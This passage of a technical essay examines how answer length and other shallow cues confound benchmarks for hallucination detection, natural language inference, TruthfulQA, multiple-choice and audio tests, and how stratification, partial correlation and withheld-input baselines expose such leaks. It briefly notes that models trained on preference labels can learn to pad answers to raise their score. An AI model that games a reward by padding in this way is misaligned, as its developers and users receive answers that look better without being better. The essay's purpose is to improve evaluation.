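| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Average length scores within about 0.05 of semantic entropy on Llama and 0.02 on Mistral. Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Even a perfect detector's scores would correlate with length if false answers are longer. But with AUCs like those in the first two rows, roughly normal lengths and equal classes, that correlation would be below 0.4. Eigenscore must therefore track length well beyond what correctness explains.

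Part of the link in earlier evaluations came from the labels. Many researchers counted an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. Suppose a correct answer of $n$ words contains all $m$ words of the reference in order. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+m}$$

With a two-word reference, this score drops below 0.3 once the answer reaches 12 words, so a full, correct sentence would count as a hallucination. In the study, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times raised the AUC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no false claims.

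One way to run the persistence test is to change the labelling method. When GPT-4o mini replaced ROUGE as the judge, with no example answers in the prompt, average AUC on Mistral fell from 0.817 to 0.656 for Eigenscore and from 0.782 to 0.712 for semantic entropy. The table above, which already uses GPT-4o mini's labels, still shows a link between length and error.

Under those labels, a refusal counts as a hallucination. The prompts called for brief answers, and a sentence declining to answer is longer than an answer like "Paris". Scoring refusals as a separate class would show how much of the link between length and the label they account for.

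### The link depends on the task

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used the number of tokens in an answer as a baseline for 46 measures of a model's uncertainty. They tested three models on four tasks, each with its own definition of an error:

| Task | What counts as an error | AUC of token count |
|---|---|---|
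| RAGTruth: answers based on a supplied text | At least one unsupported passage | 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA: short factual answers | A wrong answer | 0.61 |
| LongWiki: long factual answers | A low score for the share and number of supported claims | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal: questions about invented things | Failing to reject the premise | 0.70 |

Length is informative on three tasks but useless on LongWiki, where answers score higher for containing more supported claims. Models can also differ a lot on the same task: on questions about invented things, the AUC for length is 0.87 for Llama 2 13B and 0.57 for the 7B version. So even if hallucinations are longer on one benchmark, they may not be on another.

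The RAGTruth result has a simple possible explanation. Among the answers of Llama 2 13B, the share with a hallucination rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If an answer makes $n$ claims and each is unsupported with probability $h$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

The chance that an answer contains at least one false sentence rises from 27% to 85% if the number of sentences, $n$, becomes six times as large and the chance that each sentence is false, $h$, stays the same. Length would then be real evidence about whether an answer contains an error, however the answers were collected. It would not show whether a particular sentence is false, so a benchmark that labels individual sentences should not treat answer length as evidence about the label.

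### When length stands in for the question

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, had six models interpret 856 chest X-rays. Each model received three prompts per image: describe the findings, answer a yes/no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes). A logistic regression that uses only length predicts which outputs contain a hallucination with an AUC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of prompt and the complexity of the image raises the AUC to 0.858. Wang and Li conclude that length alone captures most of the predictable risk of hallucination.

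However, length is closely tied to the prompt. Answers to the yes/no question average 299 characters, and those to the diagnosis prompt average 1,876. Hallucination rates also differ by prompt. For InternVL2, one of the six models, they are 34% for the yes/no question and 97% and 99% for the other two prompts. These rates imply that a rule based only on whether the prompt was the yes/no question would have an AUC of 0.896 for this model. Length has an AUC of 0.908, so it adds almost nothing to that rule.

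Wang and Li also report the AUC of length within each type of prompt, which is 0.449 for yes/no questions, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.789 for diagnoses. The diagnosis figure pools six models, one of which, BiomedCLIP, picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing text. Its outputs average 128 characters, while every other model averages at least 1,399 on this prompt. BiomedCLIP also produces about two thirds of the outputs without a hallucination. A rule that used only whether an output came from BiomedCLIP would get an AUC of about 0.77.

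A hospital would presumably use one model and know which question it had asked, so most of the link between length and error would not help it, even though the link is easy to reproduce on the benchmark. A fairer test would compare outputs from one model responding to one prompt.

The figure of 0.843 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.782 AUC of raw length over all outputs. A logistic regression on length alone can only keep or reverse the order of the items, so its AUC on the same outputs can't exceed 0.782. Perhaps the regressions used only outputs with a readable confidence value.

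### Emphasis in speech

Speakers tend to stretch the words they emphasise, so duration is real evidence for a system that detects emphasis. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared text and speech models on about 90,000 words from English audiobooks. One of its reference classifiers receives only the timing of words: duration, number of speech sounds, pauses and position in the utterance.

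| Classifier | Emphasised or not | Three levels of emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Most common label of each word | 80.7% | 62.0% |
| Word timing | 83.2% | 65.0% |
| Best text model | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Best speech model | 91.0% | 84.7% |

Timing does about as well as the best text model on the two-way task. It does worse on the three-level task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a model also needs pitch and loudness to tell how strongly a speaker emphasised a word.

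The 83.2% overstates how much information stretching provides. A word like "the" is short and rarely emphasised, so duration and the number of sounds partly reveal which word it is. A lookup table that ignores the recording and gives each word its usual label gets 80.7%. Comparing the durations of different occurrences of the same word would show how much stretching contributes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make a similar comparison for a language model, using 948 words that speakers sometimes emphasised and sometimes didn't. A classifier on the model's first layer, which encodes words without their context, has an AUC of only 0.52 on this comparison, although its three-way accuracy on all words is 62.9%.

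The result is also partly circular, because a program computed the labels from pitch, loudness and word duration, so a timing classifier partly recovers one of the label's own inputs. Asking listeners to mark the emphasised words would test whether duration still predicts emphasis. In an earlier evaluation on radio news, the labelling method matched human accent marks about as well as the best supervised systems did, which is encouraging, but nobody has validated it against listeners on these audiobooks.

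If listeners' labels gave a similar result, duration would not be a shortcut on this task. Giving emphasised and unemphasised words the same average duration would remove part of what makes speech sound emphatic.

### Longer answers in preference data

Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a judge preferred. Developers use them to train language models to give answers that people like. Judges often prefer the longer answer, so length can be a strong cue to the label, as it was in the benchmark of emotion descriptions.

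Length is real evidence when the aim is to predict which answer these judges will choose, whatever their reasons. But if the label is supposed to identify the better answer, a judge who mistakes length for effort creates an artifact.

Longer answers can be better because they contain more information. The LongWiki results of Agnimo and colleagues show what the extra text can consist of. The number of supported claims in this table is approximate, since it comes from an average that caps each answer at 32:

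| Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 19.2 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9 | 10.4 | 28.5 |

Llama 2 7B's answers contain about five more supported claims than the 13B model's, but also about eleven more unsupported ones. The 7B model scores higher on the benchmark, 0.38 to 0.31, because the score gives credit for completeness. A reader who cares most about avoiding errors would choose the 13B model. Mistral's answers are the longest but contain fewer supported claims than Llama 2 7B's. These results illustrate how a judge who can't check the facts could reward a longer answer for information that is mostly wrong, although they are not preference labels.

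Researchers can separate quality from bias by editing the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. An editor then condenses each longer answer to the length of the shorter one without dropping any content, and judges still prefer it in 62% of pairs. The preference would fall from 20 points above an even split to 12, so 8 points would depend on length. Researchers can also do the reverse and pad the shorter answer with restatements. Neither method is perfect, because condensing a text can make it harder to follow and padding can make it clearer.

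The second part of the persistence test is especially hard for preference data to pass. The writers or models that produced the original answers had no particular reason to pad them. Once developers train a model to produce whatever the judges preferred, adding words becomes an easy way to raise its score. The model can then learn to write longer answers that are no better, so a link between length and quality that was real in the original data can break down.

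### Comparing items of similar length

When length predicts the label, a new detector may only be measuring length. The most direct check is stratification, which means sorting the items into bands of similar length and computing the detector's score within each band.

Take 200 invented answers, half of them short and half long:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 30 |
| False | 20 | 70 |

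Detector A gives long answers a higher score than short ones. Pairing each of the 90 false answers with each of the 110 true ones gives 9,900 pairs. The false answer is long and the true answer short in 70 × 80 = 5,600 of them, and both have the same length in 3,700. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (5,600 + 1,850)/9,900, or 0.75. Detector B ignores length but detects some false claims, and it also has an AUC of 0.75.

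The overall score can't tell these detectors apart, but the bands can. Within each band, A's AUC is 0.5 and B's is still 0.75. To summarise several bands in one number, one can weight each by its number of usable pairs. If band $k$ has $m_k$ false and $n_k$ true answers,

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_k m_k n_k\,\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\sum_k m_k n_k}$$

Agnimo and colleagues split RAGTruth into five length bands of equal size. To check the bands, they computed the AUC of token count within them. It averaged 0.54 to 0.57, down from 0.75 overall for Llama 2 13B. Length was informative overall, but the bands were narrow enough to remove most of its effect.

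Maximum sequence probability is a detector that adds up how improbable each token of an answer was, so its uncertainty score tends to grow with answer length. Its overall AUC was 0.76 for Mistral and 0.63 for Llama 2 13B. Within the length bands, its AUC stayed at 0.64 or more for Mistral but was near or below chance for Llama, so its apparent success on Llama came mainly from length.

Dividing the score by the number of tokens can reverse the length effect instead of removing it. For Llama 2 13B, this gives an AUC of 0.35, well below chance. This may be because later tokens are easier to predict, so long answers have higher average confidence even though they contain more errors.

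A detector can also pass this test. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, built one for AI agents that use software tools. It flags cases in which the agent fills in a detail the user never gave, such as a travel date. They compared it with a language model trained to judge the same tool calls from their text:

| Length of tool call (characters) | Share with an error | AUC of detector | AUC of judge |
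|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

Errors are more common in long calls, but the band alone would give an AUC of only about 0.59, and the detector does well in every band. The last band is very wide, so length still varies a lot within it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also looked at calls of 292 characters or more, where the AUC was 0.865. That group had only 31 items and a standard error of 0.08, which shows how narrow bands make estimates less precise.

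### Partial correlation and a length-only baseline

Partial correlation avoids bands by removing the linear effect of one variable from two others and correlating what is left. For variables $x$ and $y$ with $z$ held fixed, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The question a length check answers depends on the choice of $z$. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) studies a detector based on how confidently a model chooses the first meaningful token of its answer, and tests whether that confidence still correlates with length when correctness is held fixed. On PopQA, holding correctness fixed reduced the correlations from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, they fell only from −0.23 to −0.18 for Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 for Mistral, so some dependence on length remained.

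Testing whether the detector works among answers of equal length requires holding length fixed. Suppose confidence has a correlation of 0.40 with correctness and −0.25 with length, and length has a correlation of −0.30 with correctness. Holding correctness fixed, the partial correlation between confidence and length is −0.15, so the detector responds to length. Holding length fixed, the partial correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.35, so most of the detector's usefulness doesn't depend on length. Reporting only the first result would make the detector look worse than it is. Partial correlation removes only linear effects, so if very short and very long answers were both likely to be false, it could miss the pattern entirely.

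A third control is to fit a classifier on length alone, add the new detector's score as a second input, and measure how much the AUC on held-out items rises. In the example with 200 answers, adding detector A leaves the AUC at 0.75, while adding detector B raises it to about 0.85 if B's scores are roughly normal. Gabriel and Wang used this method to compare two detectors. They started with first-token confidence and added the agreement between ten sampled answers, which raised the AUC by only 0.021 on average. This suggests that the two detectors carry largely the same information.

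When inputs overlap, the order in which they are added matters, because the improvement measured for the first input includes whatever it shares with the others. In the X-ray data, adding three other inputs, including prompt type, to length raised the AUC by 0.015. Adding length to prompt type would be more informative, since the prompt is known before the model writes anything.

### Controlling for too much

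All of these controls can remove real evidence along with artifacts. If longer answers contain more errors because they make more claims, detector A is a crude but legitimate warning system for whole answers. Its AUC of 0.5 within length bands would then understate how well it could catch false answers in use.

The problem is worse if errors make answers longer. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model may add context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake can lead to others, but it tests neither mechanism. If they are real, comparing only answers of equal length would match false answers that grew unusually little with true ones that were long for some other reason. This would underrate a detector that recognises how errors build up.

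Emphasis is the clearest example, because speakers can emphasize a word by stretching it. Restricting a test to words of equal duration would leave mostly cases in which the speaker used pitch or loudness instead, and a system that reliably detects stretched words could fail it.

A detector's overall score is the relevant one for filtering unreliable answers, provided that length is still linked to reliability where the filter will run. But a claim that the detector recognises false content must be based on its score at equal length, even if that score understates what the detector can do.

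## Other shallow cues and tests that withhold part of the input

The travel group's third premise was that shallow rules that use cues other than length don't beat chance either. Researchers can test this in steps, giving a classifier a little more of each item every time but always withholding something it needs to do the task properly, such as the question that an answer belongs to.

| Check | What it can find that the check above it misses | Example |
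|---|---|---|
| Length alone | | Long false answers in HaluEval |
| A few surface measures | Habits of style that somebody thought to count | Negations in TruthfulQA |
| Word frequencies | Give-away words that nobody thought to count | "Sleeping" in SNLI |
| Part of the item, given to a trained model | Word order, grammar and relations between answer options | Ungrammatical sentences in a paraphrase dataset |
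| Part of the item, given to a strong language model | Answers that follow from knowledge or memory | Exam questions in MMLU |

The order is only a rough guide, because a check further down the table can miss what a simpler one finds. For example, some word-frequency classifiers average over the words of a text, which discards its length. A strong language model that has never seen a benchmark's labels may also miss a pattern that a small trained model learns quickly. The simple checks are also easier to interpret. If a classifier with six inputs beats chance, its author can identify which input is responsible, whereas a large network gives little more than a score.

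### Words that give the class away

In natural language inference, the obvious part to withhold is the premise, because nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen. But the word-counting classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used to sort SNLI into easy and hard items gets 67.0% right from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common class. On MultiNLI, a successor with premises from more kinds of text, it gets 52% to 54%, compared with about 35%.

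To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and class $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The value is positive if the word makes the class more likely. A word that occurs only five times may occur only in contradictions by luck, so the researchers added 100 to each word's count in each class. With three classes, this lowers the share of contradictions for such a word from 100% to 105/305, or 34%, which is close to the one third expected by chance. A word with 5,000 occurrences, 88% of them in contradictions, still has a share of 85%.

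Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, published similar statistics the same year. These are some of the SNLI words they list:

| Class | Word | Occurrences | Share in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument | 20 | 90% |
| Entailment | least | 10 | 90% |
| Neutral | tall | 44 | 93% |
| Neutral | because | 23 | 83% |
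| Contradiction | sleeping | 108 | 88% |
| Contradiction | nobody | 52 | 100% |
| Contradiction | cat | 49 | 84% |

Most of these words fit what a crowd worker in a hurry would write. People in photos are usually doing something, so "the man is sleeping" contradicts nearly all the captions. Many of the photos show dogs, and changing the dog to a cat is an easy way to write a contradiction. "Instrument" is a safe generalisation of "guitar", and "because" introduces a reason that the caption doesn't mention.

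Even the strongest of these words are rare, so the 67% must come from many weak cues. Suppose a word is twice as common in neutral hypotheses as in each of the other two classes. One such word raises the probability of "neutral" from 33% to 50%, and three raise it to 80% if they occur independently. A surface measure that counts only negations would miss nearly all of these cues.

### Grammar and word order

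Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that processes only the hypothesis, with its words in order, and tested it on ten datasets. It did significantly better than always guessing the most common class on six of them.

| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common class |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR (properties of people and things in a sentence) | 86.6% | 65.4% |
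| FN+ (paraphrases) | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK (rewritten captions) | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SNLI, the network is only two points better than the word counts of Gururangan and colleagues, so word order adds little there. FN+ is different. It has few frequent give-away words, but its makers produced hypotheses by swapping one word for a supposed paraphrase, and the bad swaps often left broken sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand and sorted them by true label and by the network's answer:

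| True label | Network answered "entailed" | Network answered "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 88% grammatical | 68% grammatical |
| Not entailed | 38% grammatical | 20% grammatical |

Grammar is clearly an available cue, because the rows differ by about 50 points. The evidence that the network used it is weaker. Among hypotheses with the same true label, those the network classified as entailed were grammatical about 20 points more often.

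The chance score on DPR depends as much on the network as on the data. A typical pair of hypotheses is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" and "People raise dogs because people are obedient". A current language model would presumably choose correctly without a premise, but the 2018 network lacked the necessary knowledge about dogs.

### TruthfulQA from 2021 to 2026

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, is a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It was meant mainly for models that write their own answers, but it also had a multiple-choice form with one correct answer and several wrong ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. The paraphrases did little harm as long as people scored each option separately, by the probability a model assigned to it. Later it became common to show a model all the options at once.

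*Gaming TruthfulQA*, by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025), describes two tricks for choosing an answer without reading the question. The first is to rule out options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be correct. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of its four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, so neither can be correct. The second trick is to pick the option that is unlike the rest. Turner went through 256 questions and worked out which options each trick would leave. Guessing among those would be right 79.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for guessing among all the options. Turner notes that 79.6% may be slightly too high because of a logical flaw in the first trick, which Alex Cloud pointed out. A program in which a language model applied both tricks to the options reached 66.6%.

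A classifier that is given one option at a time can't find this flaw, whether it measures length or counts words, because "smoking weed" is suspicious only when it appears next to "smoking marijuana".

The benchmark's authors had read a draft. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced the options with one correct and one incorrect answer, which they tried to keep similar in length and format. They also judged that models not trained on the questions were probably not exploiting the old flaw significantly. They argued that capable models should have done better on the old form if the extra options had been giving the answer away, but scores on the two forms were similar, and nearly all models did better on the new one.

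The argument is reasonable, but a model could exploit the flaw a fair amount and still score higher on the new form, because guessing also works better with two options. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It would score 80% on the new form and 69% on the old one. If the tricks let it get 40% of the remaining questions right on the old form, its score there would rise seven points to 76%, still below its score on the new form.

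Six months later, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the choices alone. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test questions and scored the model on the other half. The model reached 83% on the new TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%. They remark that reducing the options to two may even have made the correct answer easier to pick out.

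A 2026 audit by Namjoo and colleagues illustrates what such a model can exploit. Their logistic regression uses six measures of a single answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it hedges with words like "probably", its word count, its average word length and the share of words that aren't repeats. It classifies 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715.

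A length check would have missed most of this. True answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, so the attempt to keep them similar in length largely worked. Dropping word count from the six measures lowers accuracy by only 0.006, while dropping the number of negations lowers it by 0.064. The average true answer contains 0.52 negations and the average false one 0.15, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones.

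The gap between 68.9% and 83% slightly overstates how much the fine-tuned model gained from information beyond the six measures, because that model compared two answers while the logistic regression classified one at a time. Based on its AUC, the regression would be right roughly 72% of the time if it could choose between two answers. The remaining gap of about 11 points could come from other habits of wording or from knowledge.

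### Are the negations an artifact?

TruthfulQA asks about things that many people wrongly believe, so the true answer is often "no" or "nothing happens", as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. The persistence test from the discussion of length would be to check whether the link between style and truth still holds in newly written answers.

They ran something close to that test by having a language model write a true and a false answer to each of 131 factual questions, with instructions not to think about style. The six-measure classifier, still trained on TruthfulQA, picked the true answer 59.5% of the time (95% interval about 51% to 68%), so some of the link seems to persist, but it is weaker. The test is strict because it excludes yes/no questions about misconceptions, where negation would help most.

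Another set of 131 questions reverses the cues. The false answers are longer, hedged and open with a negation, while the true ones are short, plain statements. The six-measure classifier gets every question wrong, as expected, but classifiers built on language models also had trouble. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine of them on TruthfulQA's answers, and five scored below 50% on the reversed set. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B fell from 63.4% on the naturally written answers to 26.7%. A score that far below chance means that style often outweighed factual knowledge in the classifier's decisions. Part of the drop may come from confusing wording, since it is hard to write a false claim that starts with "Nothing" without contorting it. The result applies only to classifiers trained on TruthfulQA and is little evidence about models that answer the questions without such training.

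### The same six measures on other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues ran the audit on 13 other benchmarks. HaluEval's questions had by far the largest leak, nearly all of it from length. These are some of the others:

| Benchmark | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MedHallu (medical answers) | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
| MultiNLI (hypothesis only) | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| MultiRC (answers about a passage) | 0.588 | 0.574–0.601 |
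| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.542 | 0.529–0.554 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
| RTE (an older inference dataset) | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

On MedHallu, word count alone has an AUC of 0.710, so a length rule could be right about 65% of the time if the lengths were normally distributed with equal spread. Using all six measures gives 74.2% accuracy. A length check would therefore have detected the leak, but equalising the lengths could still have left much of it in place.

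PIQA's result is more reassuring than RTE's, even though PIQA technically fails the audit and RTE passes it. PIQA's AUC is significantly above 0.5, but its interval extends only to about 0.515. RTE has only 277 items, so its interval is wider and extends to 0.571, almost as high as FEVER's score.

Accuracy would have been misleading for some of these benchmarks. The classifier's 75% accuracy on OpenBookQA isn't evidence of a leak, because calling every option wrong gets the same score when three of the four options to each question are wrong.

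### Answering from the choices, with and without training

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to withhold part of the input, because one can delete the question and keep the options. Chandak and colleagues did this for several benchmarks besides TruthfulQA, each time after fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on examples:

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
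| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag (how a short text continues) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

The classifier closes 34% of the distance between chance and a perfect score on MMLU-Pro, compared with 19% on MMLU, even though having ten options per question instead of four should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. As with HaluEval, differences in who wrote the text seem to help the classifier separate right answers from wrong ones.

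When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same model with only the choices from MMLU-Pro, without fine-tuning it, it got 23%, so training on labelled examples added 18 points. Fine-tuning reverses the result on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected so that models would do worse when prompted with the choices alone. Prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but models fine-tuned on the choices alone score higher.

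*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends this for benchmarks with images. It trains a classifier on the text of the test questions and uses cross-validation to get a score for the whole benchmark and one for each question. This can show which questions become answerable once a model has learned the patterns in the test set. The usual check, which runs existing models "blind", with the image removed, and counts the questions they still answer, doesn't show this. Training on test items is legitimate here, as it was for the length-only classifier, because the classifier is meant to audit the data.

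These results show what information the answer options contain. Withholding the options instead tests whether a model uses that information when it also has the question. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* did this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It found that models trained to reason at length are especially good at using the options, and sometimes score much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that this effect can also distort comparisons between models. On medical questions, smaller models trailed their larger counterparts by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 points without them.

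### When the model simply knows the answer

One objection to these tests is that a strong model may pick the right option from general knowledge, and that this is not a flaw in the benchmark. For example, one TruthfulQA item offers the choice between watermelon seeds passing through your digestive system and watermelons growing in your stomach, and a reader can tell which is true without seeing the question.

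In 2018, Poliak and colleagues found that their hypothesis-only network beat the best published system that also used the context on SPR, 86.6% to 80.6%. Many SPR hypotheses are sentences like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a reader can judge from the meaning of the words. They consider this bias different from one caused by crowd workers' habits, because it reflects regularities in the real world.

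A strong model can also infer the missing question. In *From Small to Large*, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options. Four drugs for the same condition, for instance, would narrow down the question a great deal. A model could also have memorized the question if it appeared in the training data.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tried to find out which explanation is right. They gave 17 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, only the answer options from six benchmarks. On MMLU, almost all the models kept more than half of their usual accuracy. Shuffling the options made hardly any difference, so the models weren't relying on the position of the correct answer. Replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same subject made a large difference, with Qwen2-72B dropping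 from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU.

They then trained models on test questions from 15 subjects and compared these with 15 subjects left out of training:

| Model and benchmark | Subjects in training | Subjects left out |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart of MMLU) | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, is the main reason models can answer without the question. Their experiment shows that contamination can have this effect, but not how much it contributed to the original scores of the 17 models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The drop after replacing the wrong options is consistent with memory, but also with models inferring the question from the options, since random wrong options give few hints about it. LLaMA-2-7B gained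 nearly nine points on MMLU subjects it had not trained on, which memory of those questions can't explain.

*BenchMarker* (2026) is a tool for finding flawed questions. In its results, models are much more accurate on items that a model can answer from the choices alone, but slightly less accurate on items that the tool flags as containing a shortcut than on other items. Many of the items answerable from the choices alone are probably just easy, so a model that knows the subject gets them right with or without the question. The higher accuracy on these items may therefore not mean that shortcuts inflate scores.

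No single experiment separates knowledge from flaws, but the weaker checks help. The six surface measures contain no facts about the world, so their 68.9% can't come from knowledge. Fine-tuning on examples raises a model's score on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%. The model is unlikely to have learned that much science from seeing ten options at a time, so most of the gain probably reflects how people and models write options. Some of it may come from getting used to the task, because a model may not make full use of the options when it is first asked to answer a missing question.

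*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses two controls that require almost no resources. One is a baseline that always picks the option most often correct in training. It scores 28.1%, so the popularity of answers explains little. The other pairs each question with the options of a different question, and a model that reads the question should then fall to chance. Unlike deleting the question, this keeps the input in its normal format, so an unfamiliar prompt can't explain a low score.

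Whether it is a flaw that a model can answer questions from prior knowledge depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. A medical exam is meant to test medical knowledge, and a model that recognises the only sensible treatment among four has shown some. Prior knowledge is a much weaker defence when a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can read a passage, look at an image or listen to a recording, because a model that answers correctly without that input hasn't shown that it can use it.

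### Leaving out the image or the sound

Chandak and colleagues also tested MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images and gives ten options for each. Their classifier saw only the options, without the image or the question, and answered 51% correctly, compared with 10% expected by chance.

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) tested eight models that accept audio on three benchmarks with the audio removed, and they kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy. These percentages overstate the problem because models can still guess correctly without the audio. For example, a model that scored 60% on four-option questions with the audio and 40% without it would keep two thirds of its accuracy, but only 15 of the 35 points it had above the 25% expected by chance, or 43%. The study also cut recordings into segments and found that only 3.0% to 4.2% of the items required a model to combine information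 from several segments.

One can delete the audio or replace it with silence. Sun, An and colleagues (2026), in *UA-Bench*, chose silence of the same duration. Their benchmark consists of simulated underwater sounds in 13 classes, such as sonar pulses, data signals and the noise of fishing vessels. A model first says whether a sound is active (a deliberate signal) or passive (the noise of a vessel), and if it gets this right, it picks the exact class. Nine models took the test on 2,600 recordings and again on 2,600 matching silences. Random guessing gets 50% on the first question and identifies 7.7% of the exact classes. These are the accuracies for the exact class:

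| Model | Sound | Silence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 13.1% | 8.4% | +4.7 |
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 8.1% | 5.7% | +2.3 |
| MiDashengLM | 10.3% | 10.3% | 0.0 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 6.1% | 7.5% | −1.4 |

Audio-Flamingo-Next scored 29.5 points higher with sound than with silence on the first question, but the sound barely helped it identify the exact class. Without the comparison to silence, its 8.1% would have looked like guessing. No model did well without the audio, so the test mainly revealed weaknesses in the models rather than in the benchmark.

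Replacing each recording with silence of equal duration leaves duration as a cue. If sonar pulses are shorter than ship noise, a model can tell them apart even when both are silent. This may have happened with MiDashengLM. Its scores were the same with sound and with silence, so the sound apparently didn't affect its answers. Yet it got the first question wrong for 53% of the active signals and right for 74% of the ship noises, so it must have answered "passive" much more often for the ship noises. Apart from the wording of the questions, which came from randomly chosen templates, only duration could have differed between the two kinds of recording. Giving every item a silence of the same length would settle whether duration was the cue, as would running a duration-only classifier on the 2,600 recordings.

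### Leaving out the model

Membership-inference tests measure whether a method can tell if a particular text was in a language model's training data. Such a method should depend on the model's response to the text, so the part of the input to withhold is the model itself. If a classifier can separate training texts from other texts without using the model, a good score on the test is no evidence that a method detects training data.

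Dates are the most obvious shallow cue. An easy way to build a membership test is to use articles from before the end of the model's training as members and later articles as non-members. A classifier can then tell the two groups apart by mentions of years, new products or recent events. AudioTrace avoided this problem by choosing at random which recordings went into training.

Wording can have the same effect, as in a study by Cao and colleagues, who propose a method for detecting contaminated questions. The method shuffles the options four times and calls a question contaminated if the model picks the right option at least twice without seeing the question. To test this, they trained a model on 5,000 items from HellaSwag and mixed these with 5,000 items from MMLU that were left out of that training. The method found 84.7% of the contaminated items, and 76.4% of the items it flagged were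 contaminated, for an F1 score of 0.80. But HellaSwag's options are continuations of everyday scenes, and MMLU's are answers to exam questions. A word-frequency classifier could presumably tell them apart almost perfectly without access to the model, so this test can't show whether the method detects contamination or just differences between the two benchmarks. Their experiment with 15 subjects in training and 15 left out is better designed, because both groups came from the same benchmark. Assigning individual questions at random would be better still, since subjects also differ in vocabulary.

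## What a passed check leaves open

A dataset can have nearly equal lengths in every class and still leak its labels. MedNLI, a natural language inference dataset for medicine, is a good example. Its premises come from the medical histories of intensive-care patients. For each premise, physicians wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, compared the lengths of the hypotheses:

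| Class | Mean words | Mean, each medical term counted as one word | Median, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
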